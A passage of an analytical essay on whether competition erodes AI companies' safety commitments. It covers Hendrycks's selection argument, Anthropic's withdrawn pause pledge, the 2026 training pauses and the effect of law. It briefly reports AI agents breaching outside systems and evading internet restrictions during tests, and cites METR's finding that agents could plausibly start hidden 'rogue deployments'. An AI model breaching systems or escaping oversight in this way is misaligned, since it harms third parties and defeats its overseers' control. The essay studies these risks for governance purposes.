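Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet the three conditions for selection because companies will adapt agents to different tasks and copy the ones that work best. These conditions are easy to meet, as dog breeding also does, so knowing that agents meet them is little help in predicting which traits will spread.

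Hendrycks argues that competition may override what developers want. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have since acquired abilities that nobody planned. At each stage, developers gave up some transparency and control for better performance. Hendrycks also imagines a war in which leaders might knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they expect certain defeat without them.

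The history of chess programs and language models is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers changed to a method that could do far more and lost transparency as a side effect. They did not remove a safety feature from Deep Blue to beat a rival. This shows that people will give up transparency for a very large gain, but not whether they would drop a restraint that puts them at little disadvantage.

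The effect of a restraint on developers' share of models depends heavily on how much it slows their growth. Suppose half of all models come from developers with a certain restraint, and it reduces their growth by 2 percent per generation compared with their rivals. After ten generations, they would still make about 45 percent of all models. If the restraint reduced their growth by 20 percent, their share would fall below 10 percent. The economist Tyler Cowen asks for this kind of calculation in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) and objects that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments instead of a formal model. Hendrycks agrees that the open question is how strong the selection pressure is, but he doesn't estimate it.

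Hendrycks's other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law". He expects that the first agent will do better for its owner and that more companies will therefore copy it.

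The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy and can prefer obedient ones, as breeders have done with dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since published a paper siding with him and Friederich.

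Hendrycks's paper contains a partial answer to this objection. Buyers can choose only by what they see, so an agent that merely appears useful and honest may spread as well as one that really is. This applies even more strongly to company safety practices, because customers can try out an agent, but hardly any can check how its developer tested it or protected its weights.

From these premises, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones. Expecting companies to drop costly restraints requires only the weaker assumptions that a restraint costs a company more than it brings in and that rivals can operate without it. Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends safety research, cooperation between companies and countries, and regulation like that of American commercial aviation, where deaths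 fell by 95 percent in 20 years.

### Can a leader raise the standard?

An opposing claim is that a leading company can raise its rivals to its standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning partly that other companies should be able to adopt it. Anthropic (2026) repeated the phrase on its website in May.

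Stelling and colleagues note that when one company adopts a safety measure, others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. Regulators can then ask for that specific measure, and employees at other companies can ask why their own company lacks it.

The timing is consistent with this claim, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies within a year after Anthropic did. But the Seoul promises and METR's work might have produced much the same result without Anthropic's example. The later companies also matched Anthropic much more in having a policy than in its details.

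Several policies tie a company's safety standards to what its competitors do. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, but the threshold covers only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A Meta model therefore no longer meets the threshold once a rival's model can enable the same attack. Google DeepMind's policy allows it to treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

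If a safety standard allows each new model to be 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, the permitted risk can rise by 63 percent over ten releases without anyone breaking a rule.

There is still a good reason for such clauses. A company falls much further behind its rivals if it pauses alone than if they pause too. Pausing therefore has increasing returns to adoption, and like other burdensome practices with this property, it can last only if enough companies adopt it. A leader helps most by getting rivals to follow quickly. If they don't, it bears the disadvantage alone and has more reason to give up.

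### The withdrawal of Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. The new version has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review, as well as an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

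Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. The pledge had been less firm than it sounded, because it included the clause about competitors and the company could rewrite its policy at any time.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A leading company's example could presumably lower standards as well as raise them.

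This episode supports the prediction that competition removes burdensome restraints. Anthropic, which had promoted such policies more than anyone, dropped its most burdensome promise while its rivals continued to train models. Little made the promise hard to abandon, as lock-in would have required. Anthropic can easily revise the document, and METR lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same chapter headings as version 3.0, so the form has been more stable than the text.

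Other companies did not abandon their policies in response. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks. American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the law is at least as plausible a cause as Anthropic's example. The frameworks still had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

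A fuller framework may also fail when it becomes inconvenient. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to these policies and violations of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as an example. OpenAI has disputed the group's claim that this release broke the company's framework. Such disputes are hard to settle when the company both writes and interprets the rules.

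### The pauses and pledges of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, OpenAI stopped part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and the company wrote in a post at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

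Both companies stopped while rivals could continue, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But each pause followed an accident of the company's own, and another accident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so stopping also served the company's interests. OpenAI also lost little time in its first pause, since two weeks is about 8 percent of a six-month model generation. A better test of a pause pledge would be whether a company stops for half a year because of a danger that only its internal evaluations have found.

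In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who assess models from within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to match this, the Indian news agency ANI reported. We would expect a rival to follow this quickly if the leadership claim is right, though a pledge is also the easiest thing to match.

In mid-November, METR's list still showed version 3.4, from July, as the latest version of Anthropic's policy, so the company had not added its September pledge. Evaluators could start work without a new version, so the omission does not show that Anthropic broke the pledge.

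Some outside assessment had begun before these pledges. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. None of the twelve policies in SaferAI's study had promised evaluators the freedom to publish unfavorable findings, but METR published this one, so in this case the companies went further than their written commitments.

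### How law changes the payoffs

A fine can make it cheaper to follow a policy than to ignore it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, following the policy cost $50 million and outsiders had a 10 percent chance of noticing a breach. The expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000, so the company would save money by ignoring the policy. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion and the same 10 percent chance of being noticed, the expected fine could reach $60 million, which is more than the cost of following the policy.

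The Californian law's fines for companies that break their own frameworks might also encourage vaguer policies. A firm promise creates a legal risk, but a company can hardly violate a statement that it "may" do something.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, and may continue developing a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The sections of the Californian law that METR compares with the code require a company to describe how it handles thresholds, safeguards and deployment decisions, but don't require it to stop development if the risks are unacceptable.

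An audit requirement changes the chance of detection. If audits raised that chance from 10 to 50 percent in the example, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough, instead of $500 million. Illinois has passed an audit law, while New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. That law takes effect in January 2027, so its effect on companies' behaviour is not yet observable.

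Law can also affect conduct where companies have published no policy. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that binding Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some measures. MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI, three of the Seoul signatories that had no framework at the time, are Chinese.

### How an early format becomes hard to remove

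Legislators often write existing practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Four measures for developers recur in American and international rules.

According to METR's comparison, Senate Bill 53 requires capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights and outside assessment, all of which companies had already included in their frameworks. A format that METR and Anthropic tried out in 2023 thus became mandatory within a few years. If companies had begun with compulsory insurance instead, legislators might have built on that.

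Once a law requires a particular kind of document, ending the requirement takes new legislation. Companies also hire staff to produce the document, and auditors and customers learn to expect it. By creating these switching costs, law can lock in a practice that companies could otherwise have dropped easily. California, for example, now requires large developers to have a safety framework, though they can still rewrite it.

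The format of published safety commitments may last even if it proves poor. A company could satisfy a weak publication rule for years while its models become too capable for the tests it describes, and supporters of a stronger rule would have to overcome habits formed around the weaker one. The EU has reduced this problem by putting much of the detail in a code of practice, which is easier to revise than the AI Act.

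### What supporters of a practice should do

If practices spread by selection, someone who wants every developer to let outsiders test its models before release should make the tests faster, cheaper or more rewarding, and keep them that way. For example, shared software could shorten the tests from six weeks to one, and large customers could refuse to buy models that outsiders haven't tested. A temporary subsidy would do little lasting good, because companies would stop allowing the tests when the money ran out.

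If practices persist because of lock-in, early adoption matters more. A three-year subsidy could be enough if it brought in enough companies and gave them time to build their release schedules and customer contracts around the reviews. The quality of the first version would also matter more, because a bad format would be hard to correct later.

The history of Anthropic's policy shows that adopting a safety commitment early does little to protect it if it is only a promise on a web page. Supporters of such a commitment who rely on lock-in therefore have to tie it to things that are harder to change, such as insurance terms, supply contracts or law. Similarly, companies are more likely to keep their models' reasoning readable if their monitoring tools depend on it.

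If companies mainly copy whatever looks respectable, a well-written template can spread quickly, but companies may copy the wording without following it. Supporters should therefore write templates with measurable promises, and regularly check and publish which companies keep them.

Someone who doesn't know which account is right can start with measures that help under all of them. Getting several rivals to accept outside testing at once reduces the competitive disadvantage for each and increases the share of companies that do it. Publishing the results makes it easier to spot companies that adopt testing in name only. Timing is harder to decide, because under lock-in it is important to act before a weaker format becomes standard, while under selection there is no special reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is to require outside testing early but set a fixed date for revising how companies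 do it.
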